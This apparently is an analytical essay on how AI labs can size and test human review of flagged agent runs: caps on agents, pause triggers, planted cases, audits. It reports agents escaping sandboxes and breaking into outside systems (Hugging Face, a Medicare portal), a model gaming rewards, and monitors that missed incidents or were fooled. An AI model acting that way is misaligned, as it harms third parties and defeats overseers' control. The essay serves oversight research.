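The researcher who started a run knows what the agent was supposed to do and can often explain a flag in a minute or two. A reviewer from a separate team has to work out the agent's task from the transcript. If researchers reviewed all the flags from their own runs, the laboratory might need no extra reviewers.

But owners are poorly placed to judge some of the most important cases. They have a strong reason to catch mistakes that would spoil their own results, but less reason to catch harm to other people's work, and they may want the run to finish. If the agent caused harm by following their instructions, they would also be judging their own mistake.

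Parallel runs can also give one owner far too many cases. If a single scientist owned all 950 runs in the enzyme search and took 5 minutes to answer each question about a case, the questions would take up 48 minutes of every hour, including at night. In practice, the scientist would soon start to give very short answers.

Anthropic relies on both the employees who run agents and a separate group of researchers. According to the company's April risk update, people do most of the incident investigation themselves and talk at least partly in person, so they would probably notice if an agent tampered with their electronic messages.

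A separate reviewer adds little if they miss the same harmful runs as the owner. Suppose each would miss 40% of harmful runs. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 16%. But if the reviewer relies on the owner's explanation and so misses 80% of what the owner missed, both miss 32%. Wang and colleagues argue that a second check is most valuable when it uses evidence the first did not. They cite a study of automated payment approvals in which the best rule that counted votes wrongly blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% at the same level of safety. A separate reviewer should therefore look at the agent's actions and their results before asking the owner what happened.

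At Google, if a service causes too many incidents, the reliability team that monitors it can "give back the pager", which makes the developers solely responsible for on-call work until the service improves. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* describes a milder rule, in which excess work goes to the developers until the reliability team's operational load falls to 50% or lower. Both rules give developers a reason to build systems that cause fewer incidents.

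A laboratory could similarly return cases to researchers whose agents produce too many flags. This would encourage them to write clearer instructions and grant fewer permissions. But the agents that caused the most concern would lose independent review, and researchers could dismiss flags to reduce their own workload. The rule is therefore safer for minor, reversible problems than for serious ones.

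For serious cases, the owner could supply context while the separate reviewer makes the decision. If this cut the reviewer's time from 30 minutes to 15, the load in the enzyme example would fall from 4.75 to about 2.4. With four reviewers, cases would then wait about 3 minutes on average, slightly less than with seven reviewers and no help from owners. The saving depends on owners answering promptly, and they can't answer while asleep. A separate reviewer therefore needs the authority to pause an agent without waiting for its owner.

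## Limiting runs when review falls behind

A laboratory can start another thousand agents within minutes, but training another reviewer takes months. When cases arrive faster than reviewers can close them, the laboratory can let flagged agents continue, have its filters discard more cases, or run fewer agents. The limit it needs on runs depends partly on how much the agents can do before anyone reviews their actions.

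### What agents can do before anyone looks

A rough estimate is:

actions before review = agents running at once × actions per minute × review delay in minutes

The review delay is the time from an agent's action to a person's decision about it. In the enzyme example with seven reviewers, a case waits about 4 minutes and takes 30 to investigate, so the delay is about 34 minutes if the monitor flags the action immediately. If each agent takes two actions a minute, a flagged agent would take about 68 more actions before the decision. In the same time, 300 agents sharing a faulty instruction would take about 20,400 actions, and all 950 agents would take about 64,600.

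If reviewers work only during the day, a case raised at 6 in the evening may wait until 9 the next morning, and by then one agent has taken 1,800 actions. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for companies' security chiefs, cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, such as an employee stealing data. An agent could take about 193,000 actions in that time.

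The estimate counts opportunities for harm, and most actions are harmless. The damage the others can do depends on the agent's access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's agents now routinely have enough access to take down one of its internal services, a level of access it would have refused outright a year earlier. Anthropic thinks failures have become less likely, but a single failure could now do more damage.

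### Which actions to check beforehand

Offline review works only if somebody can still undo the action after the delay. In its April risk update, Anthropic calls offline monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation" for actions that nobody can reverse. A laboratory can therefore sort actions by how long it has to undo them:

| Kind of action | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it, or it affects people outside the laboratory | Publishing data, deleting the only copy of a file, submitting a form on a real website | Blocking monitoring, with a person deciding doubtful cases |
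| The laboratory can undo it for a limited time or at some cost | Merging code, cancelling jobs, changing a shared setting | Offline review before the time runs out |
| It is easy to undo and stays in the agent's own workspace | Editing a draft, running a test in a sandbox | No individual review, only random samples |

If the laboratory keeps deleted files for seven days, a reviewer has up to a week to notice a wrong deletion. A wrong setting in a large training job is more urgent, because each hour the job runs wastes more computing time.

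Checking every action beforehand would take far too many people. At two actions a minute, 950 agents take 114,000 actions an hour. If one in 1,000 is irreversible and people check only those, they would have 114 to check an hour, which at two minutes each would keep about four people busy. If an automated monitor allowed 95% of these, people would check only about six an hour.

The same action can belong in different rows. Cancelling one job is a minor mistake, but cancelling 500 can destroy a day's work for many people, so a blocking rule might apply only once an agent has cancelled ten. Reading a file is harmless if the agent cannot send its contents anywhere, which is one benefit of Anthropic's 2026 decision to block all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

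In April, Anthropic ran its most autonomous internal agents either in a sandbox or under a monitor that could block their actions. It had not tested these safeguards against the routes to serious harm it was assessing, and thought they reduced the risk only slightly. A laboratory with safeguards like these still needs reviewers to respond quickly, so it has a reason to limit how many agents its reviewers oversee.

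### A cap based on review capacity

To find the limit, a laboratory can set the number of cases its agents produce equal to the number its reviewers can comfortably handle:

maximum agents = target utilisation × reviewers × cases closed per hour ÷ cases per agent-hour

Seven reviewers who spend 70% of their time on cases, at half an hour per case, can handle 9.8 cases an hour. If 1% of agent-hours produce a case, the cap is 9.8/0.01 = 980 agents, just enough for the 950 in the enzyme search. The cap falls to 490 if either the case rate doubles to 2% or each case takes an hour.

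The target utilisation determines how long cases wait. At 70%, the queueing formulas from the previous section give an average wait of about 4 minutes. Raising the target to 95% would allow 1,330 agents, or 36% more, but the average wait would rise to about 75 minutes.

The case rate is hard to know at first. Suppose the laboratory records 10 cases in its first 1,000 agent-hours. The true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the right cap could be from about 530 to 2,000 agents. After 10,000 agent-hours and 100 cases, the range for the cap narrows to about 800 to 1,200. These ranges are wider if cases tend to arrive in groups. It makes sense, then, to start near the low end and raise the cap as more data comes in. A new model or a new kind of task makes the old estimate unreliable, so the laboratory should lower the cap again until it has new data.

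Some agents can also need far more review than others. Suppose 3% of agent-hours produce a case when agents can change the computing cluster, but only 0.1% do when agents work in a sandbox. A hundred cluster agents then use 3 of the 9.8 cases that reviewers can handle each hour, which leaves enough capacity for 6,800 sandboxed agents. Sub-agents have to count towards these totals. Otherwise an engineer who starts ten agents could have 310 running, including 300 sub-agents, while using only ten places under the cap.

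At a case rate of 1%, the roughly 30,000 agents Anthropic had running in August would need about 214 reviewers on duty at once. Staffing those seats around the clock, every day of the week, at about five employees per seat, would take around 1,100 people, nearly a third of the company. At a case rate of 0.1%, it would take about 110 people.

### Rules for slowing and stopping agents

A cap sets the normal level, but reviewers also need rules for when more cases arrive than expected. These triggers would suit the example with seven reviewers and 980 agents:

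| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog limit | 14 cases are waiting | No new runs start |
| Restart threshold | The backlog falls to 5 | New runs start again, a few at a time |
| Separate caps by permission | 100 agents have cluster access | Further cluster runs wait, while sandboxed runs can still start |
| Reviewed first batch | More than 50 planned runs share an instruction | 30 start, and the rest wait until people have reviewed them |
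| Night limit | Two reviewers are on duty instead of seven | The cap falls to 140 |
| Automatic pause | A monitor raises a severe flag | The agent and its sub-agents stop until a person decides |

Seven reviewers close 14 cases an hour, so a backlog of 14 takes an hour to clear if nothing else arrives. At the usual case rate, fewer than one case is waiting on average, so a limit of 14 would seldom stop anyone's work. If the case rate doubled to 2%, cases would arrive at 19.6 an hour and the backlog would reach 14 in about two and a half hours.

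Existing runs keep producing cases after new runs are refused. If runs last four hours and finish at a steady rate, the backlog peaks at about 17 cases and falls to 5 after a little over three hours. If runs last a day, the backlog would climb to about 33 before falling. A laboratory with long runs therefore needs to be able to pause agents that are already working, starting with those that have the most access.

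The restart threshold is lower than the backlog limit to keep runs from repeatedly stopping and starting. If both thresholds were 14, closing a case could release new runs, and the next new case could stop them again. Starting all the waiting runs together could also cause another burst of cases.

Reviewing a small batch first works well when every run is likely to share the same fault, as when an instruction names the wrong folder. It can also reveal less common problems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times over four days, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately switched on. According to ai.rud.is, agents acted against real targets on the live internet in ten of the runs. If reviewers had read 12 random runs before allowing the rest, their sample would have had a 66% chance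 of including at least one of those ten. With 30 runs, the chance would have been 95%. For a problem that affects one run in 100, a sample of 30 would have only a 26% chance of including it.

Reading such a batch of 30 runs takes 15 hours at half an hour per run, or about two hours if the whole team of seven shares the work. To limit this time, a laboratory could reserve the rule for large groups of runs, or for those with access to something important.

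At night, the formula gives a cap of 280 agents for two reviewers at 70% utilisation. But small teams need more slack, and at that level cases would wait almost half an hour on average. To keep the average wait at about 4 minutes, the laboratory has to halve the cap to 140. If runs last four hours, it would also need to stop starting new ones about three and a half hours before the day team leaves to prepare for the change of shift.

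An automatic pause stops a flagged agent almost immediately, without waiting for a reviewer, so it suits flags for which even a few minutes' delay is dangerous. If the agents share an instruction, the laboratory may want to pause all of them. Pausing 300 agents for 34 minutes loses 170 agent-hours, which hardly matters once a month. Five false alarms a day would lose 850 agent-hours, about 12% of the group's daily capacity. Pausing can also do damage if an agent stops halfway through changing a database, so the software should finish or undo the current step first.

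### Ground delays in air traffic

Air traffic managers in the United States have used similar limits for decades. In a *ground delay program*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds some flights to a busy airport at their departure airports. The FAA starts a program when it expects demand to exceed the busy airport's acceptance rate (how many arrivals it can take in a given time) for a lengthy period, according to the agency's *Traffic Management Initiatives*. Bad weather, such as low cloud or poor visibility, is the most common reason for a reduced rate, so the scarce resource is usually runway capacity rather than a controller's attention.

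Each affected flight receives a controlled departure time and may not leave before it. The FAA's *Ground Delay Program* explains that these times keep arrivals to a rate the airport can manage. A separate measure, the airspace flow program, does the same for flights through crowded or otherwise constrained airspace.

Ground delay programs make aircraft wait on the ground, which prevents extensive holding in the air and keeps flights from having to divert to other airports, according to the National Business Aviation Association's *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*. Similarly, an agent that hasn't started can wait without leaving a half-finished change behind. A laboratory should therefore delay new runs before it interrupts existing ones, unless an existing run looks dangerous.

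The FAA acts on forecasts, before aircraft are circling. A laboratory can also predict some of the times when review is likely to fall behind, such as the release of a new internal model, a large batch of evaluations or a night with few reviewers. Its forecasts will be less precise, because the FAA knows roughly when each flight will arrive and that it will need one landing slot, while an agent may produce no cases for review or twenty, at unpredictable times.

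These restrictions apply only where needed. A ground delay program covers a defined set of flights, such as those within a certain distance of the airport. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* acknowledges that every such measure affects customers and tells managers to use only those necessary to keep the system working. Similarly, if the only reviewers who understand the computing cluster are overloaded, a laboratory can hold back the runs that use the cluster and let the rest start.

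It also matters that a national command centre in Virginia runs the program, rather than the airlines, which bear most of the cost of the delays. An AI company, by contrast, decides for itself how many agents its reviewers can handle, and it loses research time when it limits runs.

### Anthropic's freeze and pauses in 2026

Anthropic has stopped work several times because its checks had fallen behind. Each time, it decided to stop after finding problems and had not set a trigger in advance. In February 2026, it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. For example, the model had learned to address notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks without one. Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

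Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and the April freeze on them lasted roughly a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the software behind the environments, and employees tested and repaired the environments they had created. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated each flagged environment only after somebody had fixed it.

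That 10% had already passed whatever checks existed before the freeze. A limit on new environments would have caused delays earlier, but fewer faulty ones would have entered training. Anthropic has since required every repaired environment to receive a new certification before its next use in training, so repaired environments can return only as fast as the company can certify them. The rule still depends on sound verdicts, and the company's reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags.

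The freeze covered changes to environments, not the number of agents running. The pauses that summer came closer to limiting runs. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks for rewards. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments had to wait for a person to review them, and others for an updated monitor.

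This approach resembles the permission tiers described above because Anthropic stopped the riskiest work for longest. OpenAI had already imposed a two-week pause in training after its models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes both pauses as responses to unauthorised actions by agents on the internet.

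In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its everyday internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He also said Anthropic would try waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to train later ones. The wait would give reviewers time to find problems before a model influences its successors.

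Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. The company's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The delay shows that the company will accept a major setback for safety, but it didn't result from a shortage of reviewers.

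### Adding people

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. Researchers took turns leaving model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), citing TechCrunch for the figure, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the autumn.

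These people were not extra reviewers, but if 150 engineers had reviewed full-time, they could have filled 29 seats around the clock, at about five employees per seat. At two cases an hour and 70% utilisation, with 1% of agent-hours producing a case, they could have overseen about 4,060 agents, less than one-seventh of those running in August. If only 0.1% of agent-hours produced a case, they could have overseen about 40,600, more than the company had.

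The engineers may therefore have done more good by fixing causes than by reading cases. Halving the case rate doubles the cap for the existing reviewers, as hiring a second team would. Among other changes, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and tightened the agents' sandboxes. Such changes can prevent harmful actions, and they keep working as the number of agents grows, whereas additional reviewers raise the cap only once, and only after training.

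A laboratory may need to add reviewers and limit runs at the same time. The limit gives new reviewers time to learn, and the laboratory can raise it as they start work.

### Lost research speed

A cap delays research. Cutting 980 agents to 490 for a day loses 11,760 agent-hours, and each lost hour matters more as agents improve. Anthropic argues in its article on containing Claude that, once agents can do the work of a person or a team, the loss from not using them shifts the balance strongly towards adoption, provided the products can be made safe.

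A cap on runs can reduce useful work by a smaller proportion than agent-hours, because researchers can postpone the least promising runs. Many runs are extra attempts at the same task or settings in a large sweep, and the last hundred may add little.

Running agents without a limit also causes delays. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Traffic Flow Management* explains that air traffic managers sometimes introduce delays to avoid larger ones across the system. Anthropic lost three days of training in February and about a month of changes to its environments in April. But a permanent limit that slows work by 10% loses as much time in ten months as a one-month freeze. Saving time is therefore a weaker reason for a limit than keeping faulty work from affecting models and systems before anyone notices.

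### Incentives to send people fewer cases

A cap also gives the laboratory a reason to make its monitors less sensitive. The formula divides by the case rate, so raising the monitor's threshold enough to halve that rate raises the cap from 980 to 1,960. The agents are no safer, and reviewers see fewer of their mistakes. Hurrying reviews or merging unrelated flags into one case would also raise the cap.

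Filtering can stretch reviewers' time across many more agents. In the Anthropic estimate cited earlier, researchers read about one transcript for every 100,000 agent-hours. At that rate, seven reviewers could in theory oversee 980,000 agents, but this figure reflects how much the filters discard more than how many agents seven people can meaningfully oversee.

Researchers may also be tempted to use software that nobody monitors, since an unmonitored agent produces no cases. In the incident with the deleted computing jobs, neither the agents nor the employee's use of AI was monitored. A laboratory should therefore count unmonitored agents towards the cap and assume they have a high case rate, or refuse to start them.

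The best protection is to keep people who want more runs from setting the monitor's threshold, just as airlines do not set an airport's acceptance rate. If the monitor changes, the laboratory can keep the old case rate in the formula until tests show the new version still catches known harmful runs. It can also set a minimum review time for serious cases, so nobody can raise the cap by rushing them. These measures do not remove the pressure from senior managers, who are responsible for both safety and speed.

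The incentive has some benefit. Teams that produce many cases can run more agents if they write clearer instructions, remove permissions their agents don't need, or fix a tool that often fails. The laboratory has to check that cases fell because of changes like these and not because the monitor became less sensitive.

### Competition between laboratories

A laboratory that limits its agents may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes a similar argument about pausing development. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore does not commit to following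 its industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, in which he calls a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says they rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months.

But the argument is weaker against a cap than against a complete pause. A limit that slowed research by 10% for a year would delay it by about five weeks, slightly less than the delay Anthropic chose to accept. A narrower limit that applied only to agents with dangerous permissions would delay it less. A laboratory that can't accept even that delay is in too precarious a position to promise much oversight.

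Rules that applied to every company would remove more of the disadvantage. Amodei has suggested that governments could slow AI development by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, or by blocking the training or deployment of more capable models until safeguards improve. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A rule that tied the number of agents to review capacity would offer a similar reward, since a company with better monitoring and faster investigation could run more agents.

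Such a rule would be hard to enforce from outside, because a company could change its monitor's threshold or its definition of a case. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance, because they could compare the number of running agents, the backlog and recent changes to the monitor. Anthropic has brought in staff from organisations such as METR and gives them access similar to an employee's.

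### What Anthropic's published framework requires

The monitoring measures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* do not cap how many agents one reviewer may be responsible for. Where AI systems have extensive access and could commit sabotage, the policy calls for developers to argue strongly that the systems won't cause irreversible harm. According to the policy, that argument will probably include some combination of code review, limits on access, monitoring or restricting internal use, and evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour.

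Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, contains more specific goals and dates, but no reviewer ratio or limit on concurrent runs. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to move towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for problems. By 15 January, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could influence the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.

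More complete records would close some of the monitoring gaps that let agents delete jobs unobserved, but they could also produce many more cases. If wider monitoring raised the case rate from 1% to 2%, the seven reviewers in the example could oversee only half as many agents, unless the laboratory discarded the additional cases.

A framework could limit runs without setting one ratio for every laboratory. For example, it could require a laboratory to stop starting new runs whenever a serious case has waited more than an hour, and to record who approved any exception. An evaluator could check this from records of when cases arrived and when reviewers opened them. The laboratory would still need to test separately whether the monitor had sent reviewers the right cases.

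## Testing whether the review process catches problems

If a review team receives few cases and confirms no harm, the agents may be safe, or the monitors may be missing harmful runs. The team's records would look the same either way, so a laboratory has to measure what share of harmful runs its process would find if they occurred.

### Detection across every stage

A reviewer catches a harmful run only if a monitor reads it, the monitor flags it, triage keeps the flag and the reviewer recognises the harm. The share of harmful runs that make it through all four stages is the *end-to-end detection rate*:

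detection rate = coverage × monitor × triage × reviewer

The earlier example had 100 harmful runs in a million. Suppose monitors read 90% of all runs, and the later stages perform as they did before:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful runs left |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor reads the run | 90% | 90 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 81 |
| Triage keeps the flag | 80% | 65 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 84% | 54 |

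No stage looks bad on its own, but together the stages catch 54 of the 100 harmful runs. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 65. If the reviewers were unchanged but coverage were a third, as it would be for 200-step runs at Anthropic's 0.2% sampling rate, they would catch about 20.

Multiplying the rates for each stage works only if each rate is measured on the runs that reach that stage. A reviewer who recognises 84% of obvious test cases may do much worse on the cases that triage sends. Putting test cases through the whole process is therefore safer than multiplying results from separate tests.

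A higher detection rate also makes a clean record stronger evidence that there were few harmful runs. At 54%, reviewers would miss all of four harmful runs only about 4% of the time, so a clean record suggests that there were fewer than four. At 10%, they would miss all of 28 harmful runs about 5% of the time, so a clean record suggests only that there were fewer than 28. Both figures assume that misses are independent, but a monitor with a blind spot can miss every run of the same kind.

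In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into systems at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. When it later tested its current monitors on the incident, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors for its investigation, making them better at catching this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse on something new.

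The other failure was in escalation. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery. A complete detection rate therefore needs a fifth factor, the chance that a finding reaches somebody who can act on it. OpenAI has since clarified its escalation rules. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

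A laboratory can also leave a category of activity out of its risk assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February risk report did not cover the platforms contractors use to give feedback to its models. After discovering that the filters were missing, the company raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about.

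### Planting known cases

Airports use a well-established method called *threat image projection* to measure how well screeners detect threats when real ones are extremely rare. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fictional; otherwise, it records a miss. The airport learns how often its screeners catch threats during ordinary shifts, without anyone carrying a weapon through the checkpoint.

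A lab can do the same with transcripts. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tested the second stage of one of its monitors by inserting five transcripts into one day's traffic. People playing attackers in an internal exercise had produced the transcripts. The second stage forwarded four of the five.

Four out of five is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to over 99% (a 95% confidence interval). In the worked example, reviewers would catch 19 of the 100 harmful runs at the low end and 68 at the high end. With 80 successes in 100 cases, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%. The five transcripts also came from a single exercise, so they probably represent only a few of the ways an agent could cause harm.

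Anthropic did not run a similar test on the second stage of its other monitor, which reads only the agent's output. It also changed the second-stage filters regularly without checking whether the changes made them discard more harmful runs. To check for this, a laboratory could keep a fixed set of planted cases and rerun them after every change. This takes almost no reviewer time, because software can count how many cases get through the automated stages.

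To measure the reviewers too, the laboratory has to mix planted cases into their normal work without telling them which are planted. Five a week would give 260 results in a year, enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. If the automated stages discarded some, perhaps three a week would reach reviewers, which would add little to the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. The extra harmful cases might also help reviewers notice real ones, since people are more likely to overlook things they rarely see.

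Reviewers who suspect that a strange case was planted as a test may not treat it as urgent, while those who believe it is real may pause real agents or wake a colleague. The laboratory should therefore reveal a planted case as soon as the reviewer reaches a verdict. It also makes sense for a separate team to write the cases, because the people who built the monitor will tend to think of harms it already looks for.

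A test's result depends heavily on which cases the laboratory chooses. Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 96% of one set of test conversations but only 72% of a set of synthetic examples in which a model played a misaligned AI. Neither percentage measures how often the monitor would catch real harm, and nobody knows which set resembles real harm more closely.

### Random audits of unflagged runs

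Planted cases show how well a review process finds the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers can look for other kinds by reading a random sample of the runs that no monitor flagged.

Suppose they read 300 and find nothing wrong. If 1% of unflagged runs were harmful, the chance of picking 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* runs without a fault, a good approximation is:

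highest plausible rate = 3/n

At half an hour per run, the reading time rises quickly:

| Runs read without finding a fault | Highest plausible rate | Reading time | Harmful runs this would still allow in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 150 hours | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 15,000 hours | 100 |

One person can rule out a common problem with a month of reading, but showing that a problem affects fewer than one in 10,000 runs would take that person seven or eight years of full-time work. Harmful runs can be much rarer than that. In the example, the monitor missed ten harmful runs, which were left among almost 990,000 unflagged ones. An audit would have to cover about 300,000 unflagged runs to have a 95% chance of including even one of the ten.

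These figures assume that the auditors notice every fault. If they notice only 39%, the share of silent defects that people fixed in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, then finding no faults in 300 runs shows only that the rate is below about 2.5%. Auditing fewer runs carefully can therefore be more informative than checking many quickly.

A laboratory can make better use of the same hours by concentrating on runs where a miss would matter most. For example, it could draw all 300 runs from agents with access to the computing cluster. The 1% bound would then apply only to those agents, but the laboratory would learn more about them than from a sample made up mostly of sandboxed runs. The laboratory could also audit runs that scored just below the monitor's threshold, although it couldn't use these to estimate a rate for unflagged runs as a whole.

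Anthropic has done some checks of this kind on training and evaluations. According to its April account, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They did not find many important misses. If they spent 50 hours at half an hour per transcript and chose a third at random, they read about 33 random transcripts. Even if none of those had faults, the fault rate across all transcripts could have been as high as 9%. Reading at that scale can reveal a monitor that fails often, but not one that misses rare harm.

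### Searching old transcripts

A laboratory that has kept its transcripts can search them again once it knows what to look for. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents of its own.

This first search missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR. It acknowledges that it relied on a quick search because it wanted to disclose incidents promptly.

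The company then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier, which included training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 1.9%) in which the first stage had found signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse.

The search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check, much like a test with planted cases. But a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like. The search is much better evidence about internet access than about other kinds of harm, because an agent that deleted a colleague's files inside the company might leave no web address for the first stage to find. The search also couldn't cover unrecorded runs,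 such as those of the employee whose agents deleted computing jobs.

Known incidents also make good test cases. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the first three incidents to see which they would have caught:

| System | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| Claude Code's automatic permission check | Blocked 66% of actions in the Claude Mythos 5 incident, 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident and 7% in the third |
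| Offline monitor | Flagged two of the three incidents |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. An earlier version had flagged about the same share of ordinary internal traffic in April, so this run would hardly have stood out. The monitor flagged about half of the actions during the attack by Opus 4.7. It also caught the third incident, but probably only because the agent noticed the harm and wrote about it.

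Anthropic is working to make its offline monitoring more robust, and in the meantime runs an additional monitor that looks for incidents like these. It had tested its April monitors on planted and synthetic cases, and detection rates were mostly high. Those tests did not prepare the company for an agent that was wrong about its situation, whether sincerely or because the error was convenient. This suggests that every real incident should become a permanent test case.

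### The Medicare breach

OpenAI also found serious incidents by searching old runs, and one of them shows how much time can pass at each step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

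The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the responsible agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

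OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A better monitor could have shortened the first delay, but people at OpenAI already knew about the breach during the second. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have responded better.

By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. It had not discovered or disclosed most of these until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader scored the agent's answers but did not consistently treat this behaviour as a problem. A count of June's incidents made at the end of that month would have looked reassuring, so a laboratory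 should keep updating old counts as later searches find more.

### What outsiders can judge

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring, as far as GovAI's researchers knew. It also found that outsiders could not judge the overall effectiveness of either system from what the companies had published.

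Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can still discard those flags. The test with five planted transcripts partly addresses this gap for one monitor. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports, since employees may notice only the obvious cases.

It recommends that companies do five things:

| Recommendation | What it would tell outsiders |
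|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | Coverage |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Monitor and triage together |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Reviewers' accuracy |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | How much an agent could do in the meantime |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones | Whether the second and third figures mean anything |

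Multiplying the first three figures would give an end-to-end detection rate like the one in the worked example. Anthropic has disclosed the most about the first figure, through the sampling rates described on ai.rud.is. The third figure matters just as much, but neither company appears to have published it. Outsiders should also ask how many test cases each percentage is based on.

Companies have a reason to withhold some details. Anthropic removed its description of some monitoring weaknesses from the public version of its April update because future models might learn about them from their training data. But a company can publish how many planted cases reached a reviewer without saying which ones were missed or why.

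A company can also give outside investigators confidential access. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the cybersecurity incidents gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. An investigator with this kind of access could plant test cases itself and count how many the review process catches, which would be stronger evidence than anything the company reports about its own tests.

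### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it directly addresses companies' internal use of AI. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

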